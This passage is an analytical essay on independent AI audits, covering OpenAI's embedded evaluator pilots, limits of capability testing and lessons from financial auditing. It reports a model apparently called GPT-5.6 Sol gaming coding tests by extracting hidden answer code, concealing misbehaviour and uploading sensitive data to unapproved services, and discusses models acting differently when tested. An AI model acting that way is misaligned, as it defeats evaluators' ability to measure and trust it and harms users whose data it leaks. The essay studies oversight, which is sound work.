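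Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The agreement also bans Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because the unreleased model may be the most capable of the group, and OpenAI's staff or agents may already be using it. The committee, which has authority over the company, will see those results in the complete report, but the public won't be able to tell whether it responded well to them.

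Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and is closer to a technical consultant than to an auditor. It will help find the causes of unwanted behaviour during training and improve alignment. Mother Jones complains that Goodfire promises "deep access" without defining it. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

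### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about the terms of their agreement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A member of OpenAI's technical staff replied more specifically that the "part" was the full training run of a frontier model called GPT-Next (Elbadil, 2026, *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق*).

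Assessing a full training run of a frontier model could be valuable, but it would mainly help with Apollo's claim about training. To establish whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need records of that use. So even if OpenAI's employee is right about the facts, Apollo may be unable to answer some of the questions in its original plan.

Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, similarly warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public knows about the dispute because OpenAI, to its credit, had agreed to let Apollo describe the limits of its work. Apollo called this right an essential part of the pilot.

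### How the terms compare with the promises

"Employee-like access" is ambiguous because a company's employees don't all see the same things. Someone in sales may never see a training run. METR was more precise in its October 2026 proposal for assessing unreleased models. It asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR wanted to conduct a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it gave METR a less extensive assignment.

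METR has also proposed that evaluators investigate particular incidents by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators would need several kinds of access because transcripts alone might show that an agent broke a rule, but not whether its training had rewarded similar behaviour.

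The November pilots fall well short of employee-level access by METR's measure. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. If the company chooses which employees an assessor can speak to, the assessor may never meet those who know about a problem.

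Former OpenAI researchers raised the same objection. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. Given what Altman had promised, he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The newsletter thezvi called the pilots a welcome first step, but also noted that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Readers who treat the four reports together as a verdict on the company are therefore likely to conclude more than the assessments support.

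OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The terms give her claim considerable support, since few outsiders have been able to read raw chains of thought or query checkpoints from a frontier training run. But the lack of industry standards doesn't explain why the terms fall short of the promise, because Altman chose the standard himself.

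Anthropic has similarly pledged to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and says they will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. In October Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, in addition to the paid work by Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

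METR's November study of how fast Anthropic develops its AI is some evidence of what the company will share in practice, since Anthropic gave METR a broader view of its organisation than OpenAI offered that month. But the study covered only one question, and it doesn't establish that Accenture or anyone else can look anywhere an employee can.

### Good and bad reasons for limits

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict outsiders. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a stolen model could be dangerous in itself. CNA notes that developers also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An outside evaluator may work with several competing companies, and may later take a job at one of them. Embedded assessors can also publish their findings, which ordinary employees generally can't, so a company has some reason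 to be more careful with them.

These concerns are better reasons to control what leaves the building than to limit what the auditor sees inside it. METR and Redwood's researchers worked under escort on devices that stayed at OpenAI, which reduced the risk of theft while still letting them read internal code. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then give the full report to the company's board and sometimes a regulator, and publish a redacted version.

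They also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. This is promising, but today's systems may not be reliable enough. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the AI agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A summary would also have to come from a system that the audited company couldn't manipulate.

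The pre-approved lists of employees are harder to defend. Confidentiality might justify telling an engineer not to discuss a particular trade secret, and a company could reasonably want a record of the conversation, but confidentiality is a weaker reason for letting the company decide who may speak. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what assessors investigate. I think this goes a little too far and that OpenAI has more influence over the evidence than over the conclusions, since Apollo and METR can draw and publish their own conclusions from what they see.

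Readers can allow for that influence only if they know about it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. A reader could then see, for instance, whether a finding of "no problem" came from a full search or from a small selection of records. AEF-1 doesn't cover the quality of an evaluation's findings, so an evaluator could meet the standard and still design a poor test. The standard would have been especially useful for the summer pilot, where the evaluators couldn't independently tell readers what OpenAI had redacted.

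### Where the pilots fall on the scale

The table below compares the November pilots with the three features that distinguish AAL-2 from AAL-1. The placements are my judgement, based on the announced terms, not a rating by Brundage and colleagues.

| Assessor | Non-public information | Less reliance on the company's word | View of the whole company | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Code, training records, checkpoints | Partly, through its own tests | Partly, if it can study internal use | AAL-1, approaching AAL-2 as announced |
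| METR | Records and checkpoints from one training run | Partly, through its own searches and experiments | No | AAL-1 |
| Transluce | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Partly, through its own tests | No | AAL-1 |
| Goodfire | Internal activity of models in training | Not its purpose | No | Outside the scale |

Apollo's placement depends on how the dispute with OpenAI ends. If its assessment covers only the training of one model, it belongs at AAL-1, however detailed the training records are. METR and Transluce go deeper than most earlier outside testing, but each looks at one part of OpenAI's safety work. All three would struggle to detect a determined attempt to mislead them, because OpenAI controls the systems and supplies most of the records.

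Transluce's next assessment could come closer to AAL-2. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. This would let Transluce examine both the quality of OpenAI's tests and whether the company acts on the results. The two had not finalised the details when Transluce announced the pilot.

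## What capability tests can establish

Even an auditor with all the access it wants has to draw conclusions from a limited number of tests. One usable answer can disprove the claim that a model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, but no number of harmless answers can prove it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats it as widely accepted that tests set a lower limit on what a model can do but not an upper limit.

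### Drawing out what a model can do

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because results depend on *elicitation*, the effort and tools an evaluator uses to draw out a model's abilities. A model may fail when simply asked a question but succeed with clearer instructions, more time to reason or a tool such as a web browser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having an ability (competence) from displaying it (performance).

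Changing only the number of attempts can greatly change a score. If a model solves a hacking problem on 5 per cent of its tries, an evaluator who allows one try will usually record a failure. An evaluator who allows 30 tries and counts any success as a solve will record a success about 79 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.785). Both results are accurate, but the second is more relevant if an attacker could also try 30 times. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a score reported without details of the elicitation describes one test set-up rather than the model.

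After a model's release, outsiders sometimes find better ways to draw out its capabilities. Until early 2023, people assumed that models that only produce text couldn't carry out multi-step projects. Then AutoGPT combined several copies of a language model into a program that pursues a plan. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that no internal audit had tested for this use, because it was still speculative.

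Good elicitation takes time, which evaluators often don't have. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test the biology skills of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. If a hurried evaluator finds nothing dangerous, readers need to know how thoroughly it tested the model.

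Positive results need checking too, because a model may have seen the test questions during training or may find the answers online. An evaluator can also tailor its instructions to the model so closely to one set of questions that the score no longer applies to others. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends that evaluators experiment on one set of questions and report results from another. Once an evaluator has ruled out these explanations, a success is strong evidence that the model has the capability.

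### What 300 clean runs prove

Some safety claims are about how often a model does something wrong, not whether it can. For example, a developer might say that its agent doesn't delete users' files without permission, and an auditor might watch the agent complete 300 tasks without deleting any files.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, as long as the runs are independent. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent:

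(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, an auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the "rule of three", and *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the same derivation.

The statistician Hanley set out the rule for doctors in the paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* in 1983. Another paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has been harmed yet.

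For the file-deleting agent, 300 runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 1 per cent. But a popular AI system may be used a million times a day, so a failure rate just under 1 per cent could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
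| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

An auditor could ask a chatbot 300,000 short questions. But if each question is replaced by a task that takes an agent an hour, 300,000 runs need 34 years of running time. Running thousands of copies in parallel would shorten this, but somebody would still have to pay for the computing and check the results.

A small test could easily miss a real problem. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was preparing to release in June 2026, attempt real coding tasks from its employees. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. An auditor who checked 300 such tasks would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing no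 such behaviour (0.99749^300 ≈ 0.47).

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Asking a model one question 300 times reveals little about how it would answer others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports in which AI developers gave zero or near-zero results, and found that readers often couldn't apply this kind of calculation. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Google's report on its Gemini model counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 tries. The paper looked at one selected document per developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are. It also points out that a reported "0%" could be a failure rate of almost 1 in 200, rounded to the nearest whole number.

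The tests must also resemble real use. If customers give the agent messier instructions than the auditor did, the 3/n limit doesn't apply to their use. It also doesn't apply to attackers, who search for a request that works instead of picking requests at random. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some problems, such as reliance on out-of-date information, may appear only in real use.

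*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that could reveal a rare danger with far fewer runs. Researchers start with the probability that a model will give a harmful answer to each test question, even if it never gives one during testing. They look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add questions, then extrapolate to the much larger number of questions that customers will ask. The method works only if the test questions are typical of what customers ask.

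### Three scores for one model

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It also provided the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

The evaluators gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. They wanted to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They measure how often a model succeeds at each task, fit a curve that shows success falling as tasks get longer, and find where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The horizon isn't how long a model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*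 explains.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
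| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, solving it honestly four times, failing honestly twice and cheating four times. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent, so the 50 per cent point probably lies below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the point lies well above 16 hours. Discarding the four cheating attempts leaves four successes out of six, or 67 per cent. In Sol's case, discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

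None of the three treatments is clearly right, because evaluators can't tell from a cheating attempt whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, since a sudden leap far beyond the trend would probably have shown up in those scores too. But the outside evaluation relied on the developer's own numbers for the most important question.

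METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. It warned that if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, the model might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks tests before release can't settle this, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems, which embedded evaluators may partly provide.

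METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR said it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and said readers shouldn't interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

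METR's later terms with Anthropic were better for readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could disclose whether Anthropic had removed information and whether their findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, but because they disclosed this, readers at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

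### Tests that are too easy or too tidy

Strong models are hard to measure even when they don't cheat, because an evaluator needs some tasks that the model can't do to locate the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. The model's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

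METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the first results in November 2026 in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models continued to improve quickly at tasks a computer can mark, but did worse at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

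This gap supports critics who think tests often exaggerate what AI can do. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's original tasks were too unlike real work. For instance, they involved no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely had lasting consequences. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply.

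Their criticism is a good reason not to treat a high coding score as proof that a model can run a laboratory. It's less reassuring about misuse, because someone trying to build a weapon can divide the work into tidy pieces, ask the model about each and supply the missing judgement. The same test might therefore understate how useful a model is to an attacker, even if it overstates how useful the model is to an employer.

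### How quickly results expire

A test result applies to a particular model with particular tools and safeguards. Developers change all of these, often without renaming the product. Manheim and colleagues note that within a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then gained the ability to interpret and create images. An audit of the first version would not have covered these image capabilities.

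Safeguards can change faster than models because a developer can add a filter or alter its settings without retraining the model. An outside test of safeguards, such as the one done on GPT-5.5, therefore covers only the configuration tested. A later change can make the system safer or less safe, and the old result doesn't show which.

A test result can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write programs but poses no risk of helping bioterrorists. If other companies later release better software for designing biological molecules, the model could become dangerous because it can operate that software.

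Findings about AI capabilities can quickly go out of date, as estimates of Anthropic's progress show. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's November study put Anthropic's pace in October at about double its earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

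Estimates of the acceleration rose within weeks. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR estimated 1.9 times using Anthropic's own index of test scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

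Anthropic may still have been right in August. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, so AI alone may not have doubled the pace even by October. But a reader who relied on the August statement in November would have been using evidence that left out the company's newest models.

### Criteria for tests and for results

Financial audits rely on accounting standards for how a company reports its finances and auditing standards for how an auditor checks the report. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards in the United States, and the International Accounting Standards Board writes them for many other countries. Two auditors with the same accounts may still disagree, because some entries are estimates, but they can usually point to the rule they disagree about. METR's highest and lowest estimates for Sol differ by a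 factor of more than 20, even though they came from the same runs, and the AI industry has no common rule for choosing between them.

The guidance available in 2026 was mostly about how to run tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document that year. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, record every setting, repeat each question, check automatic graders against human ones and report their uncertainty. If everyone followed this advice, some of the problems with developers' "0%" results would disappear.

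However, the document covers only automated tests that use existing sets of questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents, assessments by subject experts, and experiments that compare people with and without a model's help. An auditor of the weapon claim would want most of these. The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

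The industry's guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what its member companies do or have considered doing, and says that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It also notes that results from different assessors are hard to compare without technical standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further and requires tests to be reproducible and their results to apply outside test conditions. But an auditor could follow all this guidance and still not know how much help to a novice is too much.

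Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board. They argue that AI standards written today are unlikely to be adequate in a year, so the field needs a body that can keep revising them. They compare the board to accounting boards, which regularly issue guidance when new questions arise. Developers, auditors, regulators and the public would take part. The board would combine broad principles, such as openness about how a developer trains its models, with specific rules that it could change quickly. It might also accredit auditors.

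They would have the board consider more than test scores. Auditors would examine how a company develops its models and handles internal warnings, and would report serious problems even if the company fixed them before release. Confidentiality agreements would be public, so readers would know what an auditor might be unable to say. METR partly did this with Sol by describing its agreement with OpenAI.

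An accounting rule works better when everyone knows it, but an AI test can become useless if developers know the questions, because a model may learn the answers. Fixed limits are also a problem, because a developer forbidden to exceed a score of 50 on some scale of danger has a reason to aim for 49. A board for AI would therefore have to publish its principles while keeping many of its tests secret and replacing them often.

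The board could settle some matters by choosing a convention, such as how to report cheating or how many attempts to allow. But only research can establish that a test predicts what will happen in the world. Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and governance open, and concede that it wouldn't by itself prevent companies from gaining too much influence over the rules.

### Better than the developer's word

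Defenders of testing can grant most of this and reply that having no outside tests is usually worse, because the public then has only the developer's word. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research doubts that results generalize far beyond the test settings, but he thinks there is strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat in pursuit of goals beyond their current task.

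The reply is convincing for claims that a single example can refute. If a developer says that nobody can get past its safeguards, one success by an outsider disproves the claim. The reply also holds for common failures, since 300 realistic runs will almost certainly expose a fault that occurs one time in 20. Comparisons between models are fairly reliable too, if evaluators test both models the same way and neither has reached the top of the scale. METR could tell that Sol cheated more than the public models it had tested before, even though it couldn't determine how capable Sol was.

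The reply is much weaker for claims that a model can't do something, or does it only once in a million uses. A negative result counts for more if the same test has already detected the ability in another model, because that shows the test can work. Otherwise, the result may add little evidence beyond the developer's own claim, yet still make that claim sound more credible.

For dangerous capabilities, that extra credibility can do harm, because a developer whose model scores below the threshold usually doesn't have to add safeguards. A weak test can therefore give a developer a reason to leave out safeguards it might have added out of caution if there had been no test. A safer rule would require safeguards after an inconclusive result, as if the model had crossed the threshold, until the developer produced better evidence.

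## Financial auditing and the problem of who pays

An auditor who finds a problem still has to report it, and may lose the client by doing so. Financial auditors have faced this conflict for more than a century because the company being audited normally pays for the audit. Their history offers a lot of evidence about when private auditors report the problems they find.

### How a financial audit works

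A company's managers prepare its accounts, which show what the company owns, owes and earns. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting standards. These standards are the audit's criteria, and they include detailed rules on, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue.

The auditor starts by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. A shop that takes a lot of cash may lose some to theft, while a software company with five-year contracts may count its revenue too early. The auditor also looks at the company's internal controls, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and send it. Then the auditor gathers evidence by counting stock, asking the bank to confirm the balance and tracing entries back to invoices.

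Auditors can't check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company issued 10,000 invoices, and the auditor checks 60 at random and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the invoices are wrong. That isn't very reassuring by itself, but the auditor can also check all the biggest invoices, and if the ten largest make up half of the company's revenue, checking them covers half of the money.

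An error affects the auditor's opinion only if it is *material*, meaning large enough to influence someone who relies on the financial statements. A common rule of thumb is 5 per cent of profit before tax. For a company that earns $100 million before tax, that is $5 million, so the auditor wouldn't refuse a clean opinion over a $200,000 mistake. Auditors use a lower limit when they check individual accounts, because two errors of $3 million would together exceed $5 million.

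The auditor's opinion is usually short. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter, and an adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who can't get enough evidence gives no opinion and explains why. The auditor may also give a going-concern warning, which means the company might not survive the next year.

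American regulators generally don't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given a qualified or adverse opinion. The company therefore has a strong reason to correct errors before the auditor signs, and the public never hears about them. This benefit of auditing is very hard to measure.

### What auditors promise about fraud

Auditors who give a clean opinion promise "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many people think a clean opinion means there is no fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects and what auditors promise the *expectation gap*.

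Some of the gap comes from misunderstanding. An auditor doesn't look for every employee who pads an expense claim, and a clean opinion doesn't mean that the company is a good investment. Even an honest auditor can miss a clever forgery. But auditors do undertake to look for fraud big enough to distort the accounts, so an auditor who missed one by skipping a basic check can't blame the public for expecting too much.

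AI auditors should expect a similar gap. If Transluce reports that OpenAI's tests for deception are well designed, some readers will conclude that OpenAI's models don't deceive people. Materiality is also harder to define for AI. A $200,000 error is small next to a profit of $100 million, but a usable answer about how to build a biological weapon is no less important because the model also gave thousands of harmless answers.

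### Why an auditor might keep quiet

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the classic account of the auditor's conflict of interest. An auditor spends a lot of time in the first year learning how a new client works. After that, the audit costs the existing auditor less than it would cost a competitor, so keeping the client is profitable. The client knows this and can threaten to leave if the auditor reports something embarrassing.

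An auditor that keeps quiet also risks being exposed later. Its other clients pay for an audit partly because investors trust the auditor's name, and they may leave if that trust goes. DeAngelo argued that the profits from those clients work like a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm with many clients has a larger deposit and depends less on any one of them, so it should be more honest.

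In a simplified version, an auditor who cares only about money will report a problem if

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > future fees from the client

Suppose a small firm has a client whose future fees are worth $20 million. The firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will expose its silence, which would cost it $30 million. The expected loss is $6 million (0.2 × 30), much less than the $20 million in fees, so the firm keeps quiet. Now suppose a large firm has a client worth only $0.5 million and the same chance of exposure, but would lose $40 million in business from other clients if exposed. Its expected loss is $8 million, far more than the client is worth, so it reports. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the decision depends on the size of the client. The small firm would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 67 per cent,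 while the large firm would report if the chance was above 1.25 per cent.

Real auditors also care about doing their job properly, and a large client can make them more careful. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite research finding that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the office that audits it. This makes sense if a scandal at a bigger client would hurt the auditor more, so that the possible loss grows along with the fees.

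A more serious problem with treating the firm as one decision-maker is that a client that provides 1 per cent of the firm's income may provide most of one partner's work. That partner's career can depend on the client even if the firm could easily do without it.

### An industry with six clients

DeAngelo's argument is less comforting for AI because there are only about half a dozen frontier developers. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who all pay the same fees, and it would lose all the others if it were caught protecting one of them. It has an incentive to report that client only if the chance of being caught is above 1/(*n* − 1). That threshold is 1 per cent for an auditor with 101 clients and 20 per cent for an auditor with six. An auditor with two clients would only break even by reporting if it were certain to be caught otherwise.

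Even this assumes that the other clients would leave. Companies drop a disgraced financial auditor because investors no longer trust its audits. An AI developer has no such reason to drop a lenient auditor unless its own customers, insurers or regulators care who did the audit. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that some buyers might even prefer a developer with minimal oversight, because they would see that as a sign that it concentrates on features.

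Non-profit evaluators can refuse payment from developers, as METR does, but they can still lose access to unreleased models. An evaluator without that access has less to publish, and may find it harder to hire researchers and raise money. In one way, access gives developers more influence than fees do, because a donor can replace lost fees but can't provide access to OpenAI's training records.

After a critical report, the developer can give the evaluator less access in the next pilot, or choose a different evaluator, and cite security or a lack of time. An evaluator that expects this may soften its report even if nobody threatens it or asks for changes.

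On the other hand, a non-profit evaluator has little to offer except its credibility, so exposure would harm it badly. Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI's limits when most of its assessment was still to come. This is only one case, but it suggests that fear of losing access doesn't always keep evaluators quiet, especially if they secure the right to speak before they start, as Apollo had.

For assessors who do need the money, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. They would also rotate assessors between companies and punish any company that retaliates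 against an assessor.

They note that an assessor's own staff can have conflicts too. Many of the best-qualified people used to work for AI developers and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

A common fund would largely solve the problem of developers paying their own assessors, but developers would still control the evidence. Guaranteed pay doesn't help an assessor much without a right to see that evidence, so developers would also have to make a firm commitment to provide access.

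### Enron and Wirecard

Enron was an energy company that hid debts and losses in partnerships it left out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its accounting experts, from Enron matters after he objected to some of Enron's accounting and Enron complained about him.

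In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

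A ban on consulting would still have left Andersen with a financial reason to keep Enron as a client, because the audit fee was nearly as large as the consulting fees that people often blame. The case also fits poorly with DeAngelo's theory. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion, and the firm had thousands of other clients to lose, so under the theory it should have reported the problems. The most likely explanation is that the partners in Houston depended on Enron far more than the firm did and had too much influence over the decision.

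The failure at Wirecard, a German payments company, was more basic. EY, another of the largest accounting firms, gave it clean opinions for about a decade, while journalists at the *Financial Times* published evidence that something was wrong. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the latest accounts because it couldn't confirm that Wirecard had €1.9 billion in bank accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency.

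According to the *Financial Times*, EY failed for several years to ask a bank in Singapore directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. Fees may have made EY less suspicious, but an auditor with no interest in the fees could also make the mistake of relying on the client's evidence. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI run the same risk because they get most of their records from the company.

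### What changed after Enron

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, so they had less money to lose by annoying a client. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, now had to hire the auditor and set its pay, although the money still came from the company.

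The act also created the PCAOB, the body Brundage wants to copy for AI. Until then, the accounting profession had mostly supervised itself. The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can punish auditors. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years.

PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's files and judge whether it had enough evidence for its opinion. Their inspections make it more likely that an auditor will be caught if it is careless or keeps quiet about problems. The board's money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't punish a strict inspector by taking its business elsewhere.

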